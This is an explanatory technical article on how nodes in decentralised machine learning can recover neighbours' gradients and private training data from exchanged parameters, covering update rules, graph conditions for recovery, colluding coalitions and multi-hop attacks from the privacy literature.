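# Gradient leakage between neighbours in decentralised learning

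## How decentralised learning works and what each node sees

Decentralised learning trains a single machine-learning model on data that several parties hold separately. Each party, such as a hospital or a phone, keeps its own records and works on its own copy of the model. The parties send the numbers that make up their copies, or corrections to those numbers, directly to one another instead of to a central server. They do this partly because a server is a bottleneck and a single point of failure, and partly for privacy, because the raw records stay where they are. However, the numbers they send depend on the records. If a participant can work out from a neighbour's messages the correction that the neighbour computed on its private data, known as a gradient, then that gradient has leaked. A gradient often reveals a good deal about the data used to compute it.

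### Gradients and subgradients

A model's behaviour depends on a list of adjustable numbers, its parameters, written θ. A loss function measures how badly the model does on a training example, and training changes θ to reduce the loss. The gradient g is a list of the same length as θ, in which each entry gives the rate at which the loss rises as the matching parameter increases. Gradient descent therefore moves θ in the opposite direction, replacing it with θ − ηg, where the learning rate η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. Most systems use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes g at each step by averaging the gradients of a small random batch of examples.

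Some losses have kinks, and at a kink no gradient exists. An example is the hinge loss, a standard choice for linear classifiers with two classes. For an input x with a label y of +1 or −1 it is

ℓ(θ) = max(0, 1 − y⟨θ, x⟩),

where ⟨θ, x⟩ means the sum of the products of matching entries. When y⟨θ, x⟩ is above 1, the loss is flat and its gradient is zero. When y⟨θ, x⟩ is below 1, the gradient is −yx. At exactly 1 the two pieces meet at an angle, and there one uses a subgradient instead. A vector g is a subgradient of a convex function f at θ if f(θ′) ≥ f(θ) + ⟨g, θ′ − θ⟩ for every θ′, which means that the flat surface touching f at θ with slope g never rises above f. At the kink of the hinge loss every vector −c·yx with c between 0 and 1 qualifies. Where f is smooth, the only subgradient is the ordinary gradient.

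The hinge loss is also a simple example of why a leaked gradient matters. Below the kink, the gradient for a single example is the example itself, up to its sign. Yan, Sundaram and colleagues (2010) noted more generally in *Distributed Autonomous Online Learning* that for linear models the subgradient is proportional to the input.

### The graph, the mixing matrix and consensus

The participants form a graph in which each is a node and a link joins any two that exchange messages. At round t, node i holds parameters θ_i(t) and computes a gradient g_i(t) on its own data. It also averages its parameters with those of its neighbours, using a mixing matrix W in which W_ij is the weight that node i gives to what it receives from node j. (Yan and colleagues write the same matrix transposed.) If no link joins two different nodes, the entries between them are zero. In *Decentralized Gossip Learning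 and Federated Averaging for Histopathology Image Classification* (2026), six nodes form a ring and each exchanges models only with the two beside it. In one of the paper's settings, each node gives a weight of one third to its own model and to each neighbour's, so every row of W has three entries of one third and three zeros.

The rows of W sum to one, so each node's result is a weighted average. Many analyses also require the columns to sum to one, which gives every node the same total weight across the network, so averaging does not change the overall mean of the parameters. A matrix of non-negative numbers with both properties is called doubly stochastic. Such a matrix may not exist on graphs with one-way links, and *Unified Privacy Guarantees for Decentralized Learning via Matrix Factorization* (Bellet, Cyffers and colleagues, 2025) requires only that the rows sum to one.

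Three nodes are enough to see the mechanism. Call them P, Q and M, after a small example in Yan and colleagues' paper in which M is the node that wants the others' gradients, and let the weights be these:

| Receiving node | Weight on P | Weight on Q | Weight on M |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Q | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| M | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

Each row and each column sums to one, and every node receives parameters from the other two. Suppose the model has a single parameter, P, Q and M start at 6, 0 and 3, and no node takes gradient steps. One round of averaging brings them to 3.9, 1.8 and 3.3. A second brings them to 3.30, 2.61 and 3.09, and a third to about 3.10, 2.87 and 3.03. The mean stays at 3, and the nodes' values approach it. Consensus is the state in which all nodes hold the same parameters.

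Pasquini, Raynal and Troncoso (2022), in *On the (In)security of Peer-to-Peer Decentralized Machine Learning*, measure how far a network is from consensus by the average squared distance between two nodes' parameters. In the example, that distance falls from 18 to 2.34, then 0.25, then 0.03. In real training, gradient steps counteract this by moving each node's parameters towards a fit with its own data and away from the other nodes' parameters. How close the network stays to consensus depends on how well the graph mixes, how large η is and how much the nodes' data differ.

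### Two update rules

Decentralised SGD combines the averaging with the gradient step, and the literature does so in two orders. Yan and colleagues have each node send its current parameters, average what it receives, and subtract its own gradient step from the average:

θ_i(t+1) = Σ_j W_ij θ_j(t) − η g_i(t).

Here the node computes g_i(t) at θ_i(t), the same vector that it sends. (Their full algorithm also lets η change over time and can project the result back into a permitted region.)

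Pasquini and colleagues study the other order, which is now the more common one. Each node takes its gradient step before it sends anything, and averages afterwards:

m_i(t) = θ_i(t) − η g_i(t), which node i sends to its neighbours;

θ_i(t+1) = Σ_j W_ij m_j(t).

Gradients affect the messages one round sooner if nodes step before sending. Suppose P, Q and M all start at 1, with η = 0.1 and gradients 2, −1 and 1. If they send first, every message in the first round is 1, which carries no information about anyone's data, and the nodes end the round at 0.8, 1.1 and 0.9. If they step first, they send 0.8, 1.1 and 0.9, and after averaging they hold 0.89, 0.99 and 0.92.

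The two rules are otherwise similar. Substituting one line of the step-first rule into the other gives m_i(t+1) = Σ_j W_ij m_j(t) − η g_i(t+1), so the messages follow the same recursion as the parameters do under the send-first rule. The remaining difference is where a node computes its gradient. Under the send-first rule, node i computes it at a vector its neighbours have received, whereas under the step-first rule it uses the average θ_i(t+1), which it never sends. An eavesdropping neighbour needs both the gradient and the parameters at which the node computed it to reconstruct training examples.

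In some designs, nodes send the gradient itself. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a survey of open problems in that field, mentions a version of decentralised SGD in which neighbours average their gradient directions. A curious neighbour then does not have to infer the gradient, and Yan and colleagues give this as a reason for sending parameters instead.

Practical systems depart from both rules. The graph and W may change from round to round, communication may be limited to two nodes at a time, or a node may take many gradient steps between exchanges. *A Unified Theory of Decentralized SGD with Changing Topology and Local Updates* (Koloskova, Loizou et al., 2020) analyses all of these cases in one framework. When a node takes many local steps, its message reflects the accumulated change over all of them, which only approximates any single gradient.

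### The contrast with a central server

Federated learning, the better-known way to train on scattered data, uses a central server. In each round, the server sends the current model to the participants, who train it briefly on their own data and return their updates. The server then averages these updates to produce the next model. Privacy concerns usually focus on the server. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) takes as its standard case a server that follows the protocol but tries to reconstruct data from each participant's gradient or change in weights. The other participants see much less because they receive only the average.

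Without a server, every node sees part of what the server would have seen. Pasquini and colleagues stress that a node receives the individual model of each neighbour, whereas an ordinary participant in federated learning never receives another participant's individual model. The server still has one advantage over a node. It knows exactly which parameters each participant started the round from, because it sent them, while a node's neighbours generally do not know what average that node has just computed. This difference disappears when every node is linked to every other and all use equal weights. Pasquini and colleagues observe that, with one batch per node per round, decentralised SGD on such a graph learns exactly as federated averaging does. Every node then sees what the server would have seen. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Topology Betrays Privacy* that it is disputed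 whether decentralisation helps or harms privacy overall.

### Hospitals without a server

Bourgerie, Girdzijauskas and Fodor (2026), in *From Euclidean to Graph-Structured Data*, name healthcare and finance as the typical settings where separate institutions hold large data sets that they cannot pool. Saldanha, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Swarm learning with weak supervision enables automatic breast cancer detection*, trained a model across three sites to detect breast cancer in magnetic resonance images. University hospitals in Zurich and Cambridge kept the scans of 272 and 302 patients on their own machines, while a computer in Dresden held public data on 651 patients from Duke University.

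The sites trained separately for a fixed number of batches, exchanged and averaged their weights, and continued training from the average. Each model's score is the chance that it ranks a random malignant case above a random benign one, so guessing would score 0.5. On patients from an Athens hospital that was not involved in training, the joint model scored 0.821. The best single-site model scored 0.729 and the Zurich hospital's own model scored 0.520, so Zurich gained a lot from joining. ODELIA, an EU-funded consortium, is building open-source software for the same use, according to CORDIS's *Open Consortium for Decentralized Medical Artificial Intelligence*, the European Commission's report on the project.

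Both cases use swarm learning. *Swarm Learning And Clinical Data* (Mantovani, Scaglia and colleagues, 2026) describes how the free edition of Hewlett Packard Enterprise's swarm software picks one node at random as "epoch leader" at each exchange. All the other nodes send their parameters to the leader, which merges them and sends the result back. The system is decentralised in that it has no permanent server, but one participant acts as a temporary server at each exchange. Since every site resumes training from the same merged parameters, the next leader also has the parameters from which each site started.

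### Who is looking, and what they know

The mildest adversary is an honest-but-curious node. It follows the protocol and tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives, so the other nodes cannot detect it from its behaviour. Yan and colleagues call their node M malicious, but it is honest-but-curious because it only listens.

A coalition is a set of nodes that pool everything they observe. El Mrini, Cyffers and Bellet (2024), in *Privacy Attacks in Decentralized Learning*, assume that members share everything they know, even when the graph has no link between them. This is realistic enough, since colluding institutions can always communicate outside the network. Bellet and colleagues also discuss a much stronger observer that reads every message on the network. Some privacy guarantees hold even against that observer, but they reduce accuracy.

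A malicious node may break the protocol, mainly by sending false messages. Much of the older work on such nodes assumes that the attack is meant to damage the model. But a node can also send false messages to extract information, and *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (2025) defines participants in federated learning that are both malicious and curious.

How much a node can infer depends on what it knows beforehand. Yan and colleagues assume that every node knows all of W and every node's starting parameters. The assumption about starting parameters is mild, because it is standard practice to start all nodes from the same values. The assumption about W is stronger, and Pasquini and colleagues instead consider a weaker adversary that knows only its own neighbours in the graph. El Mrini and colleagues defend the stronger assumption. They argue that partnerships between hospitals are usually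 public, and that a node already knows its own row of W and can infer more from the column sums.

In the three-node network, M knows its own row of W, and because each row and column must sum to one, only two of the other six weights can vary independently. If M and Q collude, they can find P's row by subtraction. A larger graph leaves far more of W uncertain, but a designer who relies on keeping W secret takes a risk that is hard to quantify.

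Attacks can also differ in how much they reveal. Membership inference determines whether a given example was in a node's training data. Every patient in the Duke data had breast cancer, for example, so confirming that someone's scan is in that dataset confirms their diagnosis. Gradient recovery computes another node's gradient, exactly or approximately, from the messages. Gradient inversion then uses that gradient to fully or partly reconstruct the training examples.

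An attacker does not have to achieve these in order. Membership inference can work directly on a neighbour's parameters without any gradient, and an exactly recovered gradient may still yield only a blurred reconstruction if it averages over a large batch. Proving that the messages do not determine a gradient uniquely therefore does not prove that they reveal nothing, since a good estimate may be just as useful to an attacker.

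In the three-node network under the send-first rule, P's update is

θ_P(t+1) = 0.5 θ_P(t) + 0.2 θ_Q(t) + 0.3 θ_M(t) − η g_P(t).

If M has the weights and the learning rate, it will have every quantity in this equation except g_P(t) by the end of the next exchange.

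## When a neighbour's messages reveal its gradient

Solving P's update for the gradient gives

g_P(t) = [0.5 θ_P(t) + 0.2 θ_Q(t) + 0.3 θ_M(t) − θ_P(t+1)] / η.

The same step works for any node i under the send-first rule:

g_i(t) = [Σ_j W_ij θ_j(t) − θ_i(t+1)] / η.

An observer who knows everything that entered a neighbour's average can compute that average. Subtracting it from the neighbour's next message gives the neighbour's own gradient step.

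### The subtraction, worked through

Suppose P, Q and M hold the parameters 1, 2 and 0, the gradients of P and Q are 3 and −1, and η = 0.1. P's average is 0.5·1 + 0.2·2 + 0.3·0 = 0.9. It subtracts 0.1·3 and sends 0.6. Q's average is 0.1·1 + 0.5·2 + 0.4·0 = 1.1. It subtracts 0.1·(−1) and sends 1.2. M computes the same two averages and finds the gradients (0.9 − 0.6)/0.1 = 3 for P and (1.1 − 1.2)/0.1 = −1 for Q. In a real model with many parameters, the same weights apply to each one, so M repeats the calculation for every parameter.

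Under the step-first rule the messages follow the same recursion, so the formula only needs new labels:

g_i(t+1) = [Σ_j W_ij m_j(t) − m_i(t+1)] / η.

If the messages in one round are 1, 2 and 0, and P and Q send 0.6 and 1.2 in the next, M again finds the gradients 3 and −1. P never sent the average 0.9 at which it computed its gradient, but M had to work out that average to do the subtraction. So under either rule, whenever the subtraction works, M gets both the gradient and the parameters at which it was computed.

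A node that records many rounds can recover a neighbour's loss function as well as its gradients. In *Private Learning on Networks*, Gade and Vaidya (2016) gave three fully connected nodes one shared parameter x and a private loss function each. One node recorded 300 rounds, computed the others' gradients at each point they visited, fitted a polynomial to each neighbour's gradients and integrated it. For a neighbour whose loss was (x − 2)² + (x − 2)⁴, it obtained x⁴ − 8x³ + 25x² − 36x plus an unknown constant, which is correct. This case was easy because there was one parameter and no random batches, so all of a neighbour's recovered gradients lay on the same smooth curve. With a neural network and a fresh batch each round, the node would be fitting noisy samples of a function of very many variables.

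M needs the learning rate and P's row of W. Without η it still gets the product ηg_P, which has the gradient's direction but not its length. Knowledge of W is the more contested assumption. Lou, Yu and Wang (2015), in *Privacy Preservation in Distributed Subgradient Optimization Algorithms*, agree that a node with W and everyone's parameters needs only simple subtraction, but they doubt that a node would have W. It describes the whole network, and participants may not want to disclose how much weight they give to whom. (They go on to show that a malicious node can learn W by sending chosen values.)

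Their objection is weaker when nodes set their weights by a standard rule. Gade and Vaidya (2017) mention Metropolis weights in their sequel to *Private Learning on Networks*, which has the same title. These weights depend only on how many neighbours each node has, so anyone who knows the graph can calculate them. *How Network Topology and Data Heterogeneity Shape Decentralized Learning* (2026) mentions another option, weighting nodes by the size of their data sets, in which case M would also need those sizes.

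Each node in that paper's scheme also takes several gradient steps between exchanges, which Yu and colleagues allow too. The subtraction then gives only the total of those steps, and M knows only the first point at which the node computed a gradient.

### One missing link

Now remove the link between Q and M. P's row of W can stay as it was. (If Q gives 0.2 to P and 0.8 to itself, and M gives 0.3 to P and 0.7 to itself, every row and column still sums to one.) P therefore still sends 0.6, but M no longer knows Q's value. If that value is q, the subtraction gives

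g_P = (0.5 + 0.2q − 0.6)/0.1 = 2q − 1.

The true value q = 2 gives the true gradient, 3, but q = 1 would give 1 and q = 0 would give −1. M has no message from Q, so it can't tell which value is correct. M's error about P's gradient is twice its error about q. In general the factor is W_PQ/η, so a small learning rate magnifies any error about the hidden value.

### Three cases in which recovery is exact

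Pasquini and colleagues identify three situations in which a node can recover a neighbour's gradient exactly. They use the step-first rule and weight every contribution to a node's average equally.

A node's first message reveals its gradient g if every node starts from the same θ(0). The message is then θ(0) − ηg, and the observer can recover g without knowing W or the graph's structure. When P, Q and M all started at 1 with η = 0.1 and P first sent 0.8, anyone who received that message could compute P's gradient as (1 − 0.8)/0.1 = 2. Nodes could prevent this by starting from different parameters, although Pasquini and colleagues caution that this may affect learning.

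A neighbour's messages also reveal its gradient when the nodes have reached consensus, because the observer can then use its own parameters in place of its neighbour's. Pasquini and colleagues stress that designers cannot avoid this case, because the learning procedure is meant to reach consensus.

However, I think "exact" needs a strict reading here.

 The observer's estimate is

(θ_M − m_P)/η = g_P + (θ_M − θ_P)/η,

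so any remaining gap between the two nodes' parameters is divided by η as well. In the 2017 paper, Gade and Vaidya bound the disagreement between nodes, and once the effect of the starting values has died away, their bound shrinks only in proportion to the learning rate. The error in the estimate therefore need not shrink at all.

In the fully linked three-node network, suppose the gradients of P, Q and M have settled at 3, −1 and −2. They sum to zero, so the network as a whole has stopped moving, but each node's data still pull its parameters away from the others'. If M uses its own parameters in place of its neighbours', it gets a decent estimate of 3.65 for P but a poor one of −2.87 for Q, however small η is. Near consensus, the shortcut therefore gives a good approximation only if the nodes' parameters differ by much less than a typical gradient step.

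In the remaining case, the observer receives messages from all of the victim's neighbours, and the subtraction from the start of this section works in every round. With equal weights, the observer needs only the list of the victim's neighbours, not W itself. Pasquini and colleagues show how to find that list. The observer tries different subsets of the messages it received in the previous round and picks the subset whose average is closest to the victim's new message.

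Suppose the observer sent 2, the victim sent 1, and two other nodes sent 0 and 5. The victim's next message is 0.98. The average of the victim and the observer alone is 1.5. Adding the node that sent 0 gives 1, adding the node that sent 5 instead gives 2.67, and adding both gives 2. The closest average to 0.98 is 1, so the victim's neighbours are the observer and the node that sent 0. One number could match by accident, but an accidental match is unlikely across a model's thousands of parameters. The method relies on the gradient step being small compared with the differences between the nodes.

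The observer has to be connected to the victim for only two consecutive rounds, so a graph that changes during training is still vulnerable. Pasquini and colleagues also point out that many systems let participants choose their own neighbours. A curious node can then connect to all of its victim's neighbours.

### Which gradients the messages determine

These cases show when recovery is possible, but they do not rule out cleverer methods. Without the link from Q to M, for example, Q's values still affect P's messages in every later round, and M might be able to combine a long record of them. Yan and colleagues asked whether any such method could work. They treat the network as a linear system with unknown inputs:

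θ(t+1) = W θ(t) + u(t), y(t) = C θ(t).

Here θ(t) lists all nodes' values of one parameter, u(t) = −ηg(t) lists their unknown gradient steps, and C picks out the values that M receives. M knows W and all the starting parameters. Control theorists call such a system invertible if the outputs y uniquely determine the inputs u.

By their Theorem 2, M can determine the gradients of all nodes if it receives messages from every other node. If even one node does not send to M, M cannot determine all of them, whatever the weights are, because it receives fewer messages than there are unknown gradients. *Structural Invertibility and Optimal Sensor Node Placement for Error and Input Reconstruction* (2019) notes that a system with fewer outputs than inputs is never invertible. Without the link from Q to M, each round adds two unknown gradients, but M receives only one message, from P.

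Theorem 3 concerns a chosen set of nodes. For almost any choice of weights, M can determine the gradients of the whole set if and only if

- M receives messages from every node in the set, and
- M also receives messages from every other node that sends to a member of the set.

For a single target, this is the same condition that Pasquini and colleagues consider, in which an observer receives messages from all the victim's neighbours. They show that the condition is sufficient. Yan and colleagues had already proved that it is necessary if M has no other information about the gradients.

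The proof reduces the question to counting paths. The number of unknown inputs M can tell apart depends on the rank of the system's transfer matrix, which relates each input to each output over time. For almost any weights, this rank equals the largest number of vertex-disjoint paths (paths with no node in common) from the inputs to the outputs. *Actuator Security Index for Structured Systems* (2020) restates this standard lemma. The paths must be disjoint because two unknowns that pass through the same node arrive mixed together.

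M can single out P's gradient only if P's input adds a disjoint path that the other inputs cannot provide. Without the link from Q to M, M observes only itself and P, so there are at most two disjoint paths. The inputs of M and Q already provide two, since Q's input can travel through P. P's input therefore adds no path, and M cannot separate it from Q's. With the link restored, M also observes Q. The inputs of M and Q still provide only two paths, and P's input adds a third, so M can determine P's gradient.

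"Almost any" here means all weights except the solutions of a polynomial equation. Those solutions form a set of measure zero, so weights drawn at random from a continuous range would have zero probability of being among them. This may not cover the weights used in practice, because designers do not draw them at random. They often make them all equal, and exact cancellations might occur with such regular weights.

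In this problem, though, a direct argument covers every non-zero weight. In any history of the network without the link from Q to M, lowering Q's gradient by 10 in one round raises Q's next value by 1. In the next round, this raises P's average by 0.2 and Q's by 0.8. Raising P's gradient by 2 and Q's by 8 in that round cancels these increases, so both nodes end it exactly where they would have been. M receives the same messages in the original and altered histories, although P's gradient differs by 2. A larger change to Q would hide a larger change to P. The same construction works in any graph where the target gives non-zero weight to a node that M does not receive from. One can shift that node's value for one round and have every node that receives it adjust its gradient to compensate.

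### Connectivity is the wrong test

Yan and colleagues based a condition that a designer could check for a whole network on vertex connectivity, the smallest number of nodes whose removal disconnects the graph. According to their Theorem 5, a network protects its gradients from any single node if its connectivity is above one and no node receives messages from all the others. They argue that if a node M could recover the gradients of some set while other nodes remained hidden from it, then removing M would cut that set off from the hidden nodes, which is impossible when connectivity is above one.

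This argument has a gap, and the theorem is false as stated. A counterexample is a ring of six nodes, P–M–A–B–C–R and back to P, with an added link between M and R. Removing any one node leaves the rest connected, so the connectivity is above one, and no node receives from all the others. But P's only neighbours are M and R, and M receives from R. M therefore has everything that enters P's average and, by Theorem 3, can compute P's gradient in every round.

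If the graph's connectivity is above one, the hidden node B has a route to P that avoids M. This follows from Menger's theorem, which *A Graph Theoretic Characterization of Perfect Attackability and Detection in Distributed Control* (2015) applies to a related problem. The route does not help P if M receives messages from the route's last node, R. Higher connectivity does not solve the problem. If k nodes in a highly connected graph are all linked to one another, and a new node links to exactly those k, each of them receives everything the newcomer receives.

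The local test that does follow from Theorem 3 is whether any node receives from both a neighbour and all of that neighbour's other neighbours. A node with only one neighbour is always exposed to it. A graph is safe by this test if it has no triangles and every node has at least two neighbours, because an observer that received from a node and from another of that node's neighbours would form a triangle with them. Grids and hypercubes have no triangles, so Yan and colleagues' conclusions about those graphs stand. They also recommend expander graphs, which are sparse but well connected, though a designer would have to check the particular graph.

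They simulated training on a grid, an eight-dimensional hypercube (in which each node has eight neighbours) and a clique (in which every node is linked to every other). The model was a linear classifier with the hinge loss, trained on 256 nodes using a million synthetic examples with ten features each. The clique converged only slightly faster than the other two, which suggests that the safer graphs slow training very little. The simulations included no attack, so only the theory supports the claim of privacy on the grid and the hypercube. A simple classifier on evenly spread data is also a favourable case for a sparse graph.

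### What a protected node still gives away

Even on a graph that passes the test, every node's first gradient leaks to its neighbours. If M knows W and the starting parameters, it can compute each neighbour's first average and subtract it to recover the gradient. If all nodes start from the same parameters, M does not need W. This is consistent with Yan and colleagues' theorems, which concern the whole sequence of gradients, because a sequence can remain undetermined as a whole even when its first entry is known.

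With the hinge loss, a model whose parameters are all zero is below the kink, where the gradient reveals the training example up to its sign. In Yan and colleagues' algorithm, each node processes one example per round, so if the nodes start from zero, each reveals its first example, up to the sign, to all its neighbours.

In later rounds M is left with relations such as g_P = 2q − 1, one for each parameter in each round. M can still use these to estimate P's gradient. If it has reason to believe that q lies between 1.9 and 2.1, then P's gradient lies between 2.8 and 3.2. M can also work out Q's parameter wherever it knows P's gradient. Yan and colleagues ran another experiment on RCV1, a collection of news texts with 47,236 features, most of which are zero in any one example. Where P's example has a zero, so does its gradient, and M can solve the relation for Q's parameter. M does not know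 which entries are zero, but if it assumed that all of them were, it would be right about most of them.

The theorems also allow the gradients to take any values in any round. In the altered history above, a gradient for Q that would otherwise have stayed at −1 goes to −11, then to 7, and then back to −1. Such jumps are conceivable when each node processes a new example every round, the setting Yan and colleagues had in mind. They are much less plausible when a node computes its gradient on the same large data set each time. Gade and Vaidya (2017) make the common assumption that a small change in the parameters can change the gradient only by a correspondingly small amount. An observer who can rely on this may rule out most of the alternative histories, and attacks that assume gradients barely change between rounds can rule out even more. Non-uniqueness is therefore a weaker guarantee on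 a fixed data set than on a stream of new data.

### Colluding neighbours

The following extension to coalitions is an inference from Yan and colleagues' theorems, which concern a single observer. A coalition can determine a node's gradients in every round if its members together receive messages from that node and all of its neighbours, counting a member's own messages as received. If some neighbour's messages reach no member, the same altered-history argument applies, and the coalition cannot determine the gradients from the messages alone.

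The corner of a grid is the simplest example. It has two neighbours, and if they collude they know everything that enters its average. Away from the corners, a coalition does not need to include all of a node's neighbours. On the border of the grid a node has three, and two colluders are enough: one neighbour along the border, and the node diagonally inward on the other side, which receives from the remaining two neighbours. In the interior, where nodes have four neighbours, three colluders suffice. Applying the condition to networks of 256 nodes gives these figures:

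| Graph | Neighbours per node | Smallest coalition that can isolate a node |
|---|---|---|
| Clique | 255 | 1 |
| Ring | 2 | 2 |
| Grid, 16 by 16 | 2 to 4 | 2 at a corner or border, 3 in the interior |
| Eight-dimensional hypercube | 8 | 5 |

Vertex connectivity does matter for a stricter kind of privacy. Gupta, Gade and colleagues (2020), in *Preserving Statistical Privacy in Distributed Optimization*, state that ordinary consensus-based gradient methods need a connectivity of at least t + 1 to withstand t colluding nodes. Their standard is that the colluding nodes should learn nothing about the honest nodes' loss functions beyond their sum. Protecting individual gradients does not require this much connectivity. Two four-node rings that share one node have a connectivity of one, yet no single node can isolate another. But everything that passes between the rings goes through the shared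 node, which can track it and so estimate each ring's combined gradient over time.

The 2017 paper by Gade and Vaidya modifies the algorithm so that neighbours first disguise their loss functions with random functions that cancel in the sum. Against a coalition of f nodes, this protects each honest node's loss function if every node has at least f + 1 neighbours. Protecting the combined loss of any group of honest nodes requires a connectivity of f + 1. The proof covers losses that are polynomials of bounded degree. *Dynamics based Privacy Preservation in Decentralized Optimization* (2022) similarly shows that, under a different modification, a node stays protected as long as at least one of its neighbours is outside the coalition.

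Unmodified decentralised SGD offers less protection than either modification. On a grid whose edges wrap around, so that every node has four neighbours, three colluders can isolate any node they choose. Under either modification, the colluders would have to include all four of the node's neighbours.

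## Recovering gradients from nodes several links away

When a node trains on the same data every round and its parameters barely change, it computes nearly the same gradient each time. At the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning, El Mrini and colleagues presented an attack that exploits this repetition. The attacker, an honest-but-curious node or a coalition of such nodes, knows W and can recover gradients from nodes many links away. The researchers knew of no earlier attack that reached beyond direct neighbours.

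### Plain averaging as a set of equations

The method is easiest to follow without training. Suppose each node starts with one private number and the nodes only average, for example to find the mean of figures they do not want to disclose. If x is the list of private numbers, the nodes hold W^t x after t rounds, where W^t is the t-th power of W. Each message is therefore a weighted sum of the private numbers. The weights in node v's message after t rounds are row v of W^t, so a node that knows W can calculate them.

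Take a line M–P–Q, in which P has links to both M and Q but M and Q have no link to each other. Each link has a weight of 1/3 and each node gives itself the remaining weight, which is 1/3 for P and 2/3 for M and Q. M starts with 0, P with 6 and Q with 3. P first sends 6. One round of averaging brings P to (0 + 6 + 3)/3 = 3, and it sends that next. M now has three equations:

| What M knows | Weight on M's number | Weight on P's number | Weight on Q's number | Total |
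|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own number | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P's first message | 0 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| P's second message | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 3 |

El Mrini and colleagues call the table of weights the knowledge matrix. M subtracts a third of its own number and a third of P's from the bottom row, which leaves 3 − 0 − 2 = 1. This is a third of Q's number, so M has recovered Q's starting number, 3, without exchanging any messages with Q.

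In a larger network, the attacker writes the equations as a matrix and solves them by row reduction, which means adding and subtracting multiples of rows until each row is as simple as possible. A row with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere reveals one node's private number. A row with several non-zero entries gives only a relation between several nodes' numbers, which the attacker cannot separate. A coalition puts all its members' equations into one matrix.

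The attacker does not need many rounds. *Reconstruction of network dynamics from partial observations* (2024) shows that, in a network of n nodes, the first n successive observations are enough to determine a node's starting value if any number of them is. In one 50-node example from El Mrini and colleagues, eight rounds were enough for the attackers to expose every node they could.

### Which nodes averaging exposes

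Some simple graphs offer no protection. Parlangeli and Notarstefano (2011), in *On the reachability and observability of path and cycle graphs*, studied averaging in which every link has the same weight. Their results imply that the node at the end of a line can recover every starting value, however long the line is. In a ring, the values of any two adjacent nodes over time are enough to recover every starting value. Any node can therefore do this, because it sees its own values and its neighbours'.

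However, symmetry can protect nodes. Suppose P has another neighbour, R, which like Q has no other links. If P gives Q and R equal weights, swapping their private numbers changes nothing that M receives, so M can learn only their sum. The survey *Structural Systems Theory* (2020) likewise reports that in star-shaped networks, the outer nodes can recover the centre's value but not one another's. Suppose instead that the weight between P and Q is 0.2 and the weight between P and R is 0.3. If Q holds q and R holds r, M can remove everything it already knows from P's messages to find 0.2q + 0.3r from one round and 0.16q + 0.21r from the next, which together determine both numbers.

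In *Initial-Value Privacy of Linear Dynamical Systems*, Wang, Manchester and colleagues (2020) prove that, for almost all weights, whether an observer can recover a given node's starting value depends only on the graph. They also give an example in which particular weights protect a node that almost any others would expose. Equal weights are exceptional but common in practice, so one has to check a network with the weights it will actually use.

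El Mrini and colleagues found no simple rule that predicts exposure from the shape of a graph. In one of their four-node examples, only half the nodes are exposed, but adding a fifth node exposes all of them. They therefore measured exposure on many graphs. In random graphs where every pair of nodes is equally likely to be linked, a single attacker typically recovered many values from beyond its own neighbourhood. The share recovered rose with the number of links and with the number of attackers, which ranged from one to three.

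They also used friendship networks from Facebook, each consisting of one user's friends and the links between them. In a network of 148 people, an attacker was much more likely to expose people in its own cluster of friends, but it sometimes exposed people in other clusters too. The rank correlation between an attacker's number of neighbours and the share of nodes it exposed was 0.94, both in this kind of network and in random graphs of 50 nodes. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that attackers with more neighbours always exposed more nodes. Distance mattered less consistently: its rank correlation with successful recovery was −0.44 in the random graphs and −0.51 in the Facebook network. (They used a different measure of rank correlation for distance, so the sizes are not directly comparable with 0.94.)

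These figures are for plain averaging, where the equations hold exactly. They show which nodes an attacker could isolate in principle, but not how well the attacker could recover training data.

### From private numbers to gradients

Every round of training adds a new gradient for each node, so the attacker gains unknowns faster than equations. El Mrini and colleagues deal with this by assuming that each node's gradient is a fixed part plus random noise with a mean of zero. The unknowns are then the fixed parts, one per node for each parameter, and their number stays the same however many rounds the attacker records.

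The attacker, M, also has to remove its own influence from what it receives. M's messages change P's parameters, which affect what P later sends back. M knows W and what it sent, so it can calculate this contribution and subtract it. The remainder depends on the other nodes' gradients and on the starting parameters, which M also needs to know or estimate.

Suppose M, P and Q use the step-first rule on the same line, all start from zero, and have gradients of 1, 3 and −1 that do not change. With η = 0.1, their first messages are −0.1, −0.3 and 0.1. P's average is then −0.1, and after another gradient step it sends −0.4. M proceeds as follows:

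1. From P's first message, it finds that P's gradient step is −0.3.
2. It assumes that P took the same step in the next round, so P's average must have been −0.4 + 0.3 = −0.1.
3. That average is a third of the sum of the three first messages, so they add up to −0.3.
4. M subtracts its own −0.1 and P's −0.3, which leaves 0.1 for Q. Dividing by −η gives Q's gradient, −1.

After M removes its own contribution, P's messages have weights of (1, 0) and then (4/3, 1/3) on the steps of P and Q. These weights are rows of the knowledge matrix for training, and each row is the sum of the rows up to that point in the matrix for averaging. The two matrices therefore expose the same nodes if gradients repeat exactly.

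Real gradients do not, so the equations hold only approximately. Moreover, the errors in different rounds are related, because noise in one gradient step remains in the parameters and affects later messages. The attack uses generalised least squares, which looks for the steps that best fit all the messages while allowing for these correlations. If K is the knowledge matrix, y lists the messages after removing the attacker's contribution, and Σ describes the size and correlation of the errors, the estimate of the steps is

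û = (KᵀΣ⁻¹K)⁻¹ KᵀΣ⁻¹ y.

This estimate equals the true fixed part on average if the noise assumption holds. El Mrini and colleagues found that ordinary least squares, which ignores the correlations, gave reconstructions of similar quality.

### Why the impossibility theorem still holds

This is consistent with Yan and colleagues' theorem that M cannot determine P's gradients if Q does not send to M. The theorem lets the gradients change freely, so every round adds more unknowns than messages. If the gradients repeat, the line M–P–Q has only two unknowns per parameter in total, and two messages are enough to determine them.

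The theorem is therefore correct, but it protects a node only to the extent that its gradients are unpredictable.

The attacker does not know for certain that the gradients repeat. If it records more messages than there are unknowns, it can check whether a single set of gradients fits them all. Otherwise it may get a precise but wrong answer, with no sign of a problem.

### Reconstructions from 28 links away

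To test the attack on training, El Mrini and colleagues gave each node a single image. They mainly used CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, and logistic regression, a linear classifier. With this model, a formula recovers an image from its gradient, so any failure to reconstruct an image came mostly from the gradient recovery. They began the attack when the model was close to convergence and recorded about as many rounds as there are links between the two most distant nodes.

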